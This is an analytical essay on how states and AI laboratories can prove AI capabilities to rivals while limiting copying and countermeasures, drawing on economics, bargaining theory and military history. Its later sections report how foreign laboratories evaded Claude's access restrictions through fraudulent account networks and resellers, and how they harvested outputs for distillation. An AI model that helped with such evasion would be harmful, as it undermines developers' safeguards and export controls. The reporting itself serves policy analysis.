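# Credibly revealing AI capabilities to a rival without handing them over

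## Why proving an AI capability can give it away

A state or laboratory that builds advanced AI may want a rival to know what its systems can do. It may want to deter an attack, win better terms in a negotiation, or warn others of a danger it has found. The rival has good reason to doubt an unsupported claim, so the developer has to provide evidence, which may help the rival build the same system or defend against it.

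Here, a *capability* is something an AI system can do at a stated level, such as finding unknown software flaws without human help. A *revelation* is any deliberate act that leaves a rival better informed about a capability, such as a press statement or a live test.

The problem is much older than AI. Inventors face it when they try to sell an idea, as do armed forces with a weapon that works only because the enemy does not know about it. The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote the classic statement of the inventor's version.

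### Arrow's information paradox

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, asked whether free markets would put enough money into invention. Arrow treated an invention as information, which is hard to sell. It costs very little to send, and any one buyer can reproduce it and so break the seller's monopoly. Buyers also can't tell what information is worth before having it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost." So an inventor can't prove the worth of a new process without describing it, and describing it hands it over.

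Property rights would remove the problem by letting sellers control how others use an idea after seeing it, so that sellers could show it freely. Arrow expected the law to solve only part of the problem, because anyone who puts information to productive use reveals some of it and employees carry it from firm to firm. (Cryptographers have since looked for ways to prove a statement about a secret without revealing the secret.) Where protection is weak, buyers may simply pay what information of that kind has been worth on average, so a seller with something exceptional gets only an ordinary price.

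One of Arrow's examples matters a good deal for AI. Suppose tests show that a certain metal resists high heat, and a second inventor who hears this starts to examine chemically related metals. In Arrow's view, the second inventor is using the first discovery even without being given a formula, and ought to pay something for it. But a patent law precise enough to collect the payment would be impossibly complex. An *existence leak* is the help a rival gets from learning only that something can be done.

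### When the viewer is a rival state

Arrow's seller wants money, while a state that reveals a capability to a rival wants the rival to change its behaviour. This makes the state's task easier in one respect, because it doesn't need a contract. A rival that believes the state has a weapon will be careful in its own interest, whereas a buyer who has seen the idea can walk away without paying.

In other respects the state is worse off, because it has no patent that a foreign military will respect and no court that can award it damages. Buyers in Arrow's market only want an idea in order to use it. A rival state may also want to use the capability, but it may be just as happy to make it useless to its owner.

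Laboratories face the same audience, whether or not they mean to. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its adversaries about powerful AI, describes how the Chinese military interpreted AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power. When a company shows a model to its customers, some observers therefore see a national asset on display.

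### The layers of an AI secret

How much a revelation gives away depends on which part of the secret it exposes. The secret can be divided into five parts: that the task can be done, how well the system does it, the method, the model weights, and the system's outputs.

The existence of a capability is the least detailed information a developer can reveal, and the hardest to keep secret. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's account of its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI had no proof to copy, but rumours that someone outside the company had made a breakthrough were enough to redirect its research, and it started a targeted effort within days of hearing them.

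Performance covers how well the system does the job, how reliably and at what cost. A test score contains no instructions, but a rival can learn from the score roughly how far behind it is and whether the capability is good enough to worry about.

The method behind an AI capability would let a rival reproduce it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, estimates what such methods are worth. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that picked up a year's worth of methods would get nearly three times as much out of the chips it already owns. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal a method, so methods are hard to protect during any demonstration where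 visitors ask questions.

Model weights are the numbers a system learns in training, and for practical purposes they are the system. A laboratory can keep weights on guarded servers, unlike its staff's knowledge, but a thief who gets them gets the whole capability. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts the possible loss at years of technological advantage, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that stolen weights may run without the developer's safeguards. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them.

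Every customer sees a model's outputs, but a rival that collects them in bulk can train its own model on them until it acquires some of the same abilities, a practice called *distillation*. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that this bypasses all the security around the weights, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have documented several named Chinese entities doing it at scale. Even a single output can give something away if it describes a flaw in a program, because the program's owner then learns exactly what to repair.

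A developer can reveal one or two of these layers and keep the others secret. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. According to Ding, the company published summaries of the model's test results, which showed that the model existed and gave some indication of how good it was. It shared details of unrepaired flaws confidentially with people who could repair them. It also withheld general access, which protected the weights and kept competitors from collecting outputs in quantity. The disclosed layers still had some value to a competitor. OpenAI expanded its own programme of restricted access to cybersecurity models shortly afterwards, though Ding says public records cannot establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

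### Copying loss and countermeasure loss

Revealing a capability to a rival can hurt the developer in two ways. *Copying loss* is the part of the developer's lead that disappears because the rival gets help building the same capability, and *countermeasure loss* is the part of its advantage that disappears because the rival gets help defending against that capability.

Most weapons, such as tanks, remain effective after an enemy learns about them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) examines the exceptions, which it calls clandestine capabilities. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet ballistic missile submarines, and it kept this secret because it feared the Soviet Union would make its submarines quieter. After a spy ring revealed the secret, the Soviet Union did so, without needing to build a tracking system of its own. The United States took years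 to recover even some of its tracking ability.

The two losses can come from revealing different parts of the same secret. A software company can repair a flaw without knowing anything about the model that found it, and a laboratory can learn how to train such a model without repairing any software. Scholars of military secrecy have discussed both losses. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, weigh the political gain from signalling a secret capability against the loss of effectiveness in war. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, followed with an exchange on the risk that the technology itself will spread.

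### Why not just say so?

A state could avoid most of both losses by only describing the capability in general terms, but a state without the capability could give the same description.

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if making it takes no money or effort and binds nobody. Cheap talk matters when one side has *private information*, meaning it knows something about its own strength or intentions that the other side does not. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a firm that must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but the firm thinks there is a one-half chance that it is high. If she would enjoy the demanding job with high ability and hate it with low ability, she can tell the firm which she has, and the firm can believe her.

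If the demanding job pays enough more that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able either way, and the firm learns nothing from the claim. In Farrell and Rabin's example, the firm gains 1 by putting an able Sally in the demanding job, 3 by putting a less able Sally in the undemanding job, and 0 from a mismatch. With even odds on her ability, it expects 0.5 from offering the demanding job and 1.5 from offering the undemanding one. It therefore offers the undemanding job, even to an able Sally who told the truth.

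A state's claim to have an AI capability carries little weight, even if true, whenever weaker states would like to make the same claim. A state that fears a *preventive attack*, one meant to stop it before it grows stronger, may instead want to look weak, so its denials carry just as little weight.

A claim has *credibility* when the listener has reason to believe it, given what the speaker stands to gain. Farrell and Rabin say that listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Ding reports that OpenAI's chief executive, in an interview, explained the Mythos announcement as "fear-based marketing."

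Keeping a capability secret avoids the problem of disbelief but creates a worse one, because a threat cannot deter a rival that has never heard of it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a Doomsday Machine that will destroy all life on earth if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons, but it has not told anyone. After an American general launches an attack, the Soviet ambassador reveals the machine, and Dr. Strangelove points out that its whole purpose "is lost … if you keep it a secret!"

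Green and Long point out that the film's case is easy because the machine did not depend on secrecy to work. The Soviet Union could have announced it, and even let inspectors in, without any military disadvantage. An AI system whose value lies in software flaws that nobody else has found does depend on secrecy. Even in the film, an announcement alone might not have been believed. When the ambassador finally describes the machine, another American general takes it for a "commie trick."

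### Showing a part to sell the rest

People do sell ideas, despite Arrow's disclosure paradox. For instance, they show a prototype at a trade fair without handing over the documents or letting anyone take it apart. *The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002) explains why this can work. The seller gives away part of the idea, and buyers infer from the amount disclosed how much the seller still holds.

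In their model two firms pursue the same innovation. A firm that succeeds alone earns a prize Π. If both succeed, or neither does, nobody earns anything. Each firm has a chance α of succeeding by its own efforts, and the seller's know-how would raise that chance to θ, a figure that only the seller knows. The steps run as follows:

1. The seller discloses know-how that would raise the chance to r, which cannot exceed θ. Both firms may use it freely.
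2. The firms bid for the rest. Their contracts depend only on something a court can check, namely whether the winning bidder goes on to earn the prize. If it does, it pays the seller. If it earns nothing, the seller pays the firm a sum L, the seller's *bond*.
3. The seller accepts one bid and reveals the remainder to that firm alone.

Provided that L is smaller than αΠ, the seller's best disclosure is

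r = L/Π + (1 − L/(αΠ)) × θ

and the seller can expect to earn L(θ − α)/α.

Suppose the prize is 100, the firms' own chance is 0.2, the seller's know-how would raise it to 0.6, and the seller can put up a bond of 5. The formula gives a disclosure level of r = 0.5. The seller gives away all but the last 0.1 of the idea and expects to earn 10 of the 40 the whole idea could have brought. With a bond of 10, disclosure falls to 0.4 and expected earnings double. As the bond approaches zero, the seller discloses nearly the whole idea and expected earnings approach zero.

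The firms have two reasons to believe that a seller who shows 0.5 holds 0.6. First, a seller with only 0.4 cannot show 0.5. Second, a seller with exactly 0.5 could show all of it and pretend to hold more, but would gain nothing by doing so. The contract in this example pays the seller 45 if the firm wins the prize and takes a bond of 5 if the firm loses. Because this seller has nothing further to hand over, they would lose the bond more often, and pretending would earn them 7.5 on average, the same as honesty would.

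Little of this applies to rival states. The seller profits by selling the remainder to one of two competing bidders, whereas a state wants to keep it, so there are no bids and the rival doesn't later find out what the remainder was. Firms also have legal protection. Anton and Yao note in later work that confidentiality agreements are ubiquitous, and courts sometimes find an implied one where the parties signed nothing. A state can stake money or reputation on a claim, but no court will make it forfeit either if the claim is false. The model also leaves out countermeasures, since the worst a firm can do in it with free know-how is use it.

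*Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) is closer to the case of a rival. In its model, the disclosure reaches a competitor whose decision to imitate depends on how large an advance it infers. The same inference that earned the seller a better price in the earlier model can now lead the competitor to imitate.

One part of the argument still holds between states. Nobody can demonstrate an ability they lack, so a genuine demonstration sets a minimum for the rival's estimate. But the rival has little evidence of whether the state can do more than it showed. In the market, the bond made it unprofitable to hint at more than one had. Without a substitute for the bond, a state that has shown everything can hint at more as freely as one that has held a great deal back.

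## Deciding whether to reveal or conceal

A state with a secret capability has to weigh what it would gain by revealing it to a rival against what it would lose. Political scientists usually explain the gain in terms of bargaining. Two states in a dispute can settle or fight, and a rival that knows it would probably lose a war should accept a settlement that is worse for itself.

### Why hidden strength can lead to war

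*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) is about why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach an agreement that would avoid war. War is destructive, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory the war would produce.

Fearon imagines two states dividing $100. If they go to war instead, it costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 on average to each state, so any split that gives both more than $30 is better than fighting. But if each state is certain it would win, each expects war to be worth $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

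Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same information would reach the same estimate of who would win, so a disagreement like this must come from private information. Leaders could, in principle, tell each other what they know, but this would only be cheap talk, and a weak state has a reason to claim that it is strong. In Fearon's model, when a state can announce for free how hard it will fight, its opponent makes the same demand whatever the announcement.

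In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had written to the embassy in London three days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

States also have a reason to hide their real strength. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, so they refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once. The Japanese had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and they knew how much their own army had improved. According to Fearon, most historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe mere claims about the quality of Japan's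 army, and explaining the plan of attack would have made it less likely to succeed.

### A worked example

Fearon left the theory of this trade-off to others, but the same bargaining model can show roughly how large a loss is worth accepting.

Suppose states A and B are disputing a prize worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. B thinks A has a 0.4 chance of winning. But A has an AI system, unknown to B, that raises A's chance to 0.7.

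If A keeps the system secret, it can expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a war. B expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, so B will hand over at most 50, and A would rather fight.

If A reveals the system, B learns the true odds and can also start preparing against it. Let *d* be the amount by which B's countermeasures reduce A's chance of winning. B now expects (0.3 + *d*) × 100 − 10 from a war. If A makes the final demand, which B can only accept or reject, A can ask for everything except that amount:

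(0.7 − *d*) × 100 + 10

This is more than 60 as long as *d* is below 0.20. A should therefore reveal the system if the countermeasure loss is smaller than the two sides' combined war costs, which here are 20, or 0.20 of the prize. A settlement saves both sides' costs, and the state that makes the final demand can take the whole saving. Since the AI system added 0.3 to A's chances, revealing it is the better choice as long as A loses less than two thirds of that advantage.

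B may gain as well. If *d* is 0.1, they settle at 70 for A and 30 for B, while the war would have left them with 60 and 20 on average.

The example depends on several assumptions. Both states care only about their average return, the prize can be divided in any proportion, and both know what a war would cost. B believes what A shows it and has time to prepare before any fighting starts. Neither side breaks the agreement afterwards, and A has no later disputes in which it would miss the secret. Changing the assumptions one at a time, with everything else as before, gives different limits:

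| Situation | Revealing pays if *d* is below |
|---|---|
| A makes the final demand | 0.20 |
| The two sides split the savings from avoiding war equally | 0.10 |
| B makes the final demand | 0 (it never pays) |
| B has only an even chance of being convinced, but prepares either way | 0.10 |
| Revealing also costs A 5 because B copies the system | 0.15 |
| B already thinks A's chance is 0.6 | 0.10 |
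| A war would cost each side only 2 | 0.04 |

In the next-to-last case, B would already hand over 70 without seeing anything, so A gains less by revealing more. The last case matters for AI because an attacker may lose very little by carrying out some attacks, such as those on computer networks. When fighting causes only small losses, a settlement avoids little, so even a small loss from countermeasures is enough to make secrecy the better choice.

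### Pretending to be weak

A state that expects to fight may hide its strength during negotiations too. In the autumn of 1950, China wanted to stop American forces from taking over North Korea, but it gave them little sign of how seriously it was preparing to fight. It secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into the country over mountain roads, and they hid from aircraft during the day. American commanders thought there were at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" and began an offensive to finish the war, but the Chinese army decisively defeated them.

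In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev (2009) asks why China didn't show its army to try to prevent the American offensive. A visible army might have deterred the Americans, but if it hadn't, their air force would have known where to bomb and their generals might have sent more troops. By hiding its army, China gave up some chance of deterrence to improve its chances in the war.

In Slantchev's model, a state that may be strong or weak makes a single demand of a rival. The rival either accepts or goes to war, and it can pay for extra forces before fighting. These are worth the money only against a strong opponent. A weak state would not risk making a large demand, so a rival that receives one can infer that it faces a strong state and should arm. To avoid this, a strong state will sometimes make the same modest demand as a weak one. It accepts a smaller gain if the rival agrees in return for facing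 an unprepared opponent if there is a war.

Slantchev finds that strong states pose as weak least often when surprise is most valuable. A rival with more to lose from being unprepared arms as a precaution, which makes it harder to fool. Suppose that the rival starts with even odds that its opponent is strong, and that extra forces cost 0.10 of the prize and would raise its chance of winning by 0.05 against a weak opponent and by 0.25 against a strong one. Slantchev's formulas imply that the rival will arm if it puts the probability of facing a strong opponent above 0.25, and that a strong state will pose as weak one time in three. If extra forces would instead raise the rival's chance against a strong opponent by 0.45, the rival will arm at any probability above 0.125, and a strong state will pose as weak only one time in seven.

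The same would hold for a secret AI system that attacks software. If the rival already expects such attacks and is repairing everything it can, the owner gains less by hiding the system.

### When proof costs nothing

In the models discussed so far, war happens partly because a strong state has no free and believable way to prove its strength. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, points out that the strong state in Slantchev's model would prove its strength and settle if it could. In a related model by Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), states arm in secret, which leaves them unsure of each other's strength. According to Lindsey, Meirowitz and Sartori also found that states stay at peace once they can reveal their forces perfectly.

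Armies have sometimes found such a proof. In September 1862, during the American Civil War, a Confederate army of about 24,000 surrounded a Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. After refusing several demands to surrender, the garrison's commander, John Wilder, asked to see the "overwhelming force" for himself. The Confederates let him ride along their lines and count the guns, and he surrendered. In the worked example's terms, *d* was close to zero, because a small garrison could do very little with an accurate count.

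Lindsey argues that states may keep secrets even when proof is free and completely believable. In the model, an attacker can use an obvious plan or a less obvious one, and only the attacker knows how good the less obvious plan is. The defender must decide which plan to prepare for. If the attacker reveals what it knows, the two sides settle and split equally what they save by avoiding war.

Suppose that a strong attacker has a 0.5 chance of winning if the defender prepares for the right plan and a 0.625 chance if it prepares for the wrong one. If the attacker reveals its plan, it gets a settlement worth 0.5 of the prize. An attacker certain of surprise would do better by fighting if its losses from the war were worth less than 0.125 of the prize. With an even chance of surprise, that threshold falls to about 0.06.

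Lindsey applies this to the Gulf War of 1991. American planners expected about 10,000 casualties from a direct assault on Iraqi forces in Kuwait, and Iraqi leaders thought that losses on this scale would push the United States into a negotiated settlement. But the Americans planned to send their main attack through the desert to the west, a maneuver called the "left hook", and expected three to five thousand casualties. They could have proved the plan workable with little more than a phone call, because much of the satellite navigation equipment it required was on sale to civilians and Iraq could have sent a few vehicles to test whether the desert was passable. The United States kept the plan secret because Iraq could have moved its best troops in response.

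Weak states can benefit from secrecy too, because a defender that overestimates them may guard the wrong place. In 1756 Britain believed France was about to invade across the Channel, although France had no troop transports in its Channel ports. Britain kept an unnecessarily strong fleet at home, and France took the Mediterranean island of Minorca. Britain's mistake gave France an opportunity to attack, whereas in most models of bargaining, a state that overestimates its rival makes larger concessions, which keeps the peace.

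Lindsey also finds that war is most likely when the value of surprise is moderate. If surprise would be devastating, the uninformed state makes a generous offer to avoid the risk. If surprise is worth little, the informed state loses little by revealing what it has and settling.

Lindsey offers the two wars as illustrations, so they don't show how often states fight for this reason, but they do show that giving a rival believable proof can do a state more harm than good. Wilder's ride revealed how large an army was, while disclosing the left hook would have revealed where an army was going. An AI developer might similarly distinguish between showing that it has a very capable system and showing how it intends to use that system.

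### Two tests for a long rivalry

A state has only one chance to use its secret in a single crisis, but great powers compete for decades. Green and Long argue that this longer competition can make revealing a capability worthwhile even when it depends on secrecy. A state that hides its best capabilities throughout a long peace gets no political benefit from them.

They propose judging a capability by how unique it is, meaning whether its owner has another way to do the same job, and by how well the rival could respond. A state should be more willing to reveal a capability that it can replace or that the rival would be slow to counter.

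Two cases from the 1980s show the extremes of this choice. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet military communications, including the control of nuclear forces. Green and Long call concealment the obvious choice, because the programme offered a rare advantage in war and exploited weaknesses that the Soviet Union could have fixed fairly easily.

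In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and the United States released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about it. The release revealed to the Soviet Union which conversations the Americans could hear, but the United States had other ways of listening. Changing Soviet procedures and encryption would also have been expensive, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist major changes. A rival's ability to respond to a disclosure therefore depends on its bureaucracy as well as its engineers.

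Their main case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines. Early Soviet missiles had short ranges, so the submarines carrying them had to patrol fairly close to the American coast. American submarines could follow these Soviet submarines for weeks. In 1978, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Run Silent, Run Deep*, the USS *Batfish* shadowed one for almost 9,000 miles, apparently without being detected.

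The United States kept its tracking methods secret but was less secretive about its intentions. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) reviewed official statements about Soviet missile submarines and concluded that a reasonable analyst would have inferred from them that American forces meant to hunt the submarines. In 1985 Navy Secretary John Lehman said so openly.

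By then the United States had a smaller lead to protect. Cote's history of this contest, *The Third Battle* (2000), calls the years from 1960 to 1980 the American navy's "Happy Time" and the 1980s a period of "acoustic parity", when Soviet submarines had become much harder to hear. Longer-range missiles also let the Soviet Union keep its submarines in *bastions*, home waters protected by its own ships and aircraft.

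Green and Long conclude that the case confirms their predictions. It is better evidence than a single episode because it covers several decisions over a long period. But Green and Long proposed the tests themselves, and the case concerns one country and one kind of warfare.

The spy ring that gave away American tracking of Soviet submarines is also an accidental example of what revealing a capability can achieve. Sumner Shapiro, director of naval intelligence in 1978, believed the leak made Soviet leaders realise that the submarines they relied on for retaliation were vulnerable. This is one official's opinion, and nobody can say what a deliberate, more limited disclosure would have achieved.

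AI could bring back the same dilemma at sea. In a scenario from an OpenAI paper, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. A state that could suddenly find its rival's submarines would have to decide whether to say so.

### What the two tests leave out

In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work, Holmes (2020) objects that a state doesn't have to choose between full secrecy and full disclosure. A navy can show that it can hit ships at a certain distance while hiding the technical details of the missile and its sensors. States have handled many new weapons this way, as a later section describes.

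Holmes adds that secret weapons may perform badly when they are finally used, because crews can't practise realistically with something that almost nobody is allowed to know about. Green and Long describe a similar problem among planners. Many participants in war games, even classified ones, aren't allowed to know about secret programmes, so they have to trust that these exist and will work. One American official who runs such games called the programmes "magic pixie dust".

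The tests also cover only countermeasure loss. A capability can pass both and still be worth hiding because of copying loss, the danger that Allison and colleagues discussed. Suppose a laboratory has several different systems that can design better computer chips. It could replace any one of them, and a rival can't defend itself against a better chip. But the rival could still learn from a demonstration which line of research to pursue, which would shorten the laboratory's lead.

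The effects of copying also last beyond a single dispute. The worked example used a fixed loss of 5, but the true figure would depend on how many later disputes the lead would have affected. It would also depend on who else was watching, because other states might learn from a capability shown to one rival.

### Revealing during a crisis

A rival needs time to counter or copy a capability, so a state might wait for a crisis before revealing it. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, 2024), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses a formal model of two great powers in a crisis to work out when this makes sense. It describes three situations.

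A state that is much stronger than its rival realises can reveal a new weapon instead of moving fleets or troops. This works only if the rival notices the display and understands what it means. The paper therefore recommends combining the display with diplomacy and other messages to make sure the rival's intelligence services notice it.

If the two sides are about equally strong and one is taking reckless risks, perhaps because its leaders fear losing something at home, the other can reveal a capability to make those leaders reconsider. To do this, it needs good intelligence about who makes the decisions and what they are afraid of.

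A state whose forces have done badly elsewhere may also reveal a capability in order to repair its reputation. Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to show off new weapons more often than the United States in the coming years, because the war in Ukraine has lowered other countries' estimates of the Russian army.

These conclusions are more hopeful about disclosure than Lindsey's. Jensen and colleagues focus on how a display changes the rival's estimate of the military balance, whereas Lindsey focuses on how the rival would use the information in battle. Which matters more depends largely on how quickly the rival can respond. Making a fleet of submarines quieter takes years, much longer than a crisis would last, but a rival can sometimes repair a software flaw within days.

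The CSIS report also assumes that the rival will interpret the display roughly as intended. But it admits that agencies tend to exaggerate threats and that factions inside a government seize on whatever reports support their position. When that happens, revealing a capability can cause the escalation it was meant to prevent.

### Questions to ask about an AI capability

Suppose a state has an AI system that can find unknown flaws in a rival's military software without human help. The state could use the following questions to decide whether to reveal the system.

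1. What does the rival already believe? If it followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, it may assume that leading laboratories have systems like this one. A demonstration would then change its estimate only a little, and even a small loss could outweigh the benefit.

2. What should the rival do differently, and can the state get it to do so? Revealing the system makes sense if it would win a concession or stop a planned attack. A private laboratory usually has no demand to make of a foreign government, so its own government might get the benefit while the laboratory suffers the copying loss.

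3. What happens if the state stays silent? The state may be able to get an acceptable settlement on the rival's current beliefs. If the alternative is a long and expensive war, it can afford to give away much more than if the alternative is a cheap cyber operation.

4. How much of the advantage could the rival remove, and how soon? It can repair a particular flaw once it knows where to look. Protecting itself against a system that keeps finding new ones is much harder, because it would have to improve the security of all its important software.

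5. Could the state replace what it gives away? If the system finds dozens of serious flaws a week, showing one costs little. If it has found only two in a year and both are in the rival's command network, the case looks more like CANOPY WING.

6. Would the demonstration help the rival to build its own system? Even a display that reveals no flaws carries an existence leak. The state should include the value of its lead in later disputes, and the chance that other countries will copy the system too.

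7. What if the rival doesn't believe it? The state could then lose part of its advantage and still have to fight. In the worked example, an even chance of disbelief halved the loss that A could afford.

8. Does the system work outside the laboratory? A state that has kept it secret from most of its own forces may not know. It should find out before it makes a threat that relies on the system.

9. Might the rival attack while it still can? The worked example assumes that B will settle once it knows the odds and that A will honour the settlement. If B instead expects A's AI to keep improving and A's demands to keep growing, it may prefer to fight now, however convincing the demonstration was.

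## Estimating what a demonstration gives away

Before a state or laboratory reveals an AI capability, it needs to estimate how much sooner its rival will have that capability as a result. That depends on what the rival learns, and the five possibilities below run roughly from least to most harmful. The rival may learn only that the task is possible, or which problem to work on. It may be able to work out the method from the developer's earlier publications. If it can question the system at length, it can train a model on the outputs. If it gets into the system itself, it may not need to copy anything.

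### Learning that the task is possible

A rival that believes a revelation learns that the capability is achievable, even if the revelation is only a press statement with no figures. A laboratory with ten promising projects usually doesn't know which of them can work, so it spreads its staff and computing power across them. Once it learns that a competitor has succeeded with one, it can concentrate on that project and keep going after failures that might otherwise have led it to give up.

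In September 2024 OpenAI showed o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Until then, models had improved largely because developers used more computing power to train them. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, describe the advance as a different type of scaling law, in which a model does better by using more computing power on each answer.

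The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on January 20, 2025. R1 is an *open-weight* model, meaning anyone can download its weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long such models took to match the scores of publicly available closed ones, and puts R1 130 days behind. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 exactly 130 days before R1, on September 12, 2024.

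DeepSeek may have had more to go on than the news that o1 existed. In a September 2026 advisory on distillation, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuse the company of collecting the outputs of American models since at least late 2024, partly to train R1. But several of the models they list came out after R1, so it's unclear how much these outputs helped the original R1. DeepSeek caught up in 130 days with whatever help it had, and nobody knows how long it would have taken if OpenAI had kept o1 secret.

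### Knowing where to look

A rival can act on a claim without believing it. If a laboratory says that its AI has found a weakness in a particular encryption method, a sceptical government can still assign a few mathematicians to check. Naming the task therefore tells the rival where to look, and a more specific description leaves less to search.

Rivals can react quickly. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese laboratory MiniMax was collecting answers in bulk from Claude, Anthropic's family of models, when Anthropic released a new version. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

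### Working out the method from old publications

Researchers publish papers and give talks for years before their laboratory has anything to announce, and the announcement then helps readers judge which of those ideas worked. Suppose a laboratory's staff have published four training methods, and the laboratory later reveals how fast its new system is and what it costs to run. If only one of the methods could produce that speed at that cost, a rival can ignore the other three.

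Exact test scores, prices and technical reports all leak information this way, because each figure rules out some explanations. The developer can't withdraw its old papers, but it can check what a rival could learn by combining them with a planned announcement. It can also leave out the most useful part, as Google did when it withheld the quantum circuits behind one of its results.

Software repairs leak information in a similar way. Firefox's developers publish changes to the browser's code before users receive the update. A repair shows where the flaw is, though it doesn't explain how to attack it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each.

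### Training on the outputs

When a developer sells access to a model or lets outsiders ask it a great many questions, rivals can use the answers to train their own models. According to Anthropic, they can train a model directly on good answers or collect tens of thousands of tasks for it to practise on. Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which gave it a reward signal for training by trial and error. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produced step-by-step examples for a model to learn from.

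In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April. By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories. *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (ClawBeat, 2026) puts one Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges, which may include those reported in June.

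| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, politically safe answers to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use by AI agents |
| Alibaba (September figure) | 151 million | step-by-step reasoning |

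OpenAI made its own accusation on February 12, 2026, in a memo to a US House committee. The memo described methods but not volumes. According to The News, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had disguised where their requests came from and had written code to collect outputs automatically. OpenAI called this an effort to "free-ride" on American work, the Taipei Times (2026) reported.

These accounts come from companies with an interest in the outcome. Anthropic, for example, uses its findings to argue for the American limits on chip exports that it already supported. But it does say that it identified the laboratories by matching internet addresses, payment methods and details of the requests, and that in DeepSeek's case it traced accounts to particular researchers. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese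 state newspaper Global Times, quotes the industry expert Tian Feng, who points out that AI companies everywhere use distillation. Tian sees the accusations as an attempt to hold China back.

It's much harder to estimate how far the outputs advanced these laboratories. NSA, CISA and FBI describe "significantly shorter" development times but don't say by how many months. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic have measured how much distillation contributed to China's AI sector as a whole. In a White House memo described by ASIS, Michael Kratsios warns that distillation lets foreign companies release products that appear to perform comparably on *select* benchmarks. If the products are comparable only on those benchmarks, the rival has gained less than its scores suggest.

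A supervised demonstration gives away far fewer outputs than a product on sale. A visitor who asked one question a minute for eight hours would leave with 480 answers. At that rate, it would take more than 300 such days to match even DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the four. But a few outputs can be informative if they show how the system works, as foreign scientists found with the fallout from hydrogen bomb tests.

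### Getting into the system

A rival that can use a system has its capability without building anything. According to *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* in Tom's Hardware, Chinese military researchers used Claude to write 16 tools for suppressing Taiwan's air defences.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but it found that Chinese laboratories got around this through resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account Anthropic closes. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers.

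The fraudsters most often got in through accounts for education, security research and start-ups. A laboratory that wants outsiders to confirm what its model can do would probably give researchers access through a similar programme, which fraudsters could also exploit. It can reduce this risk by running the tests itself on its own computers, but the outsiders then have to trust that it ran them honestly.

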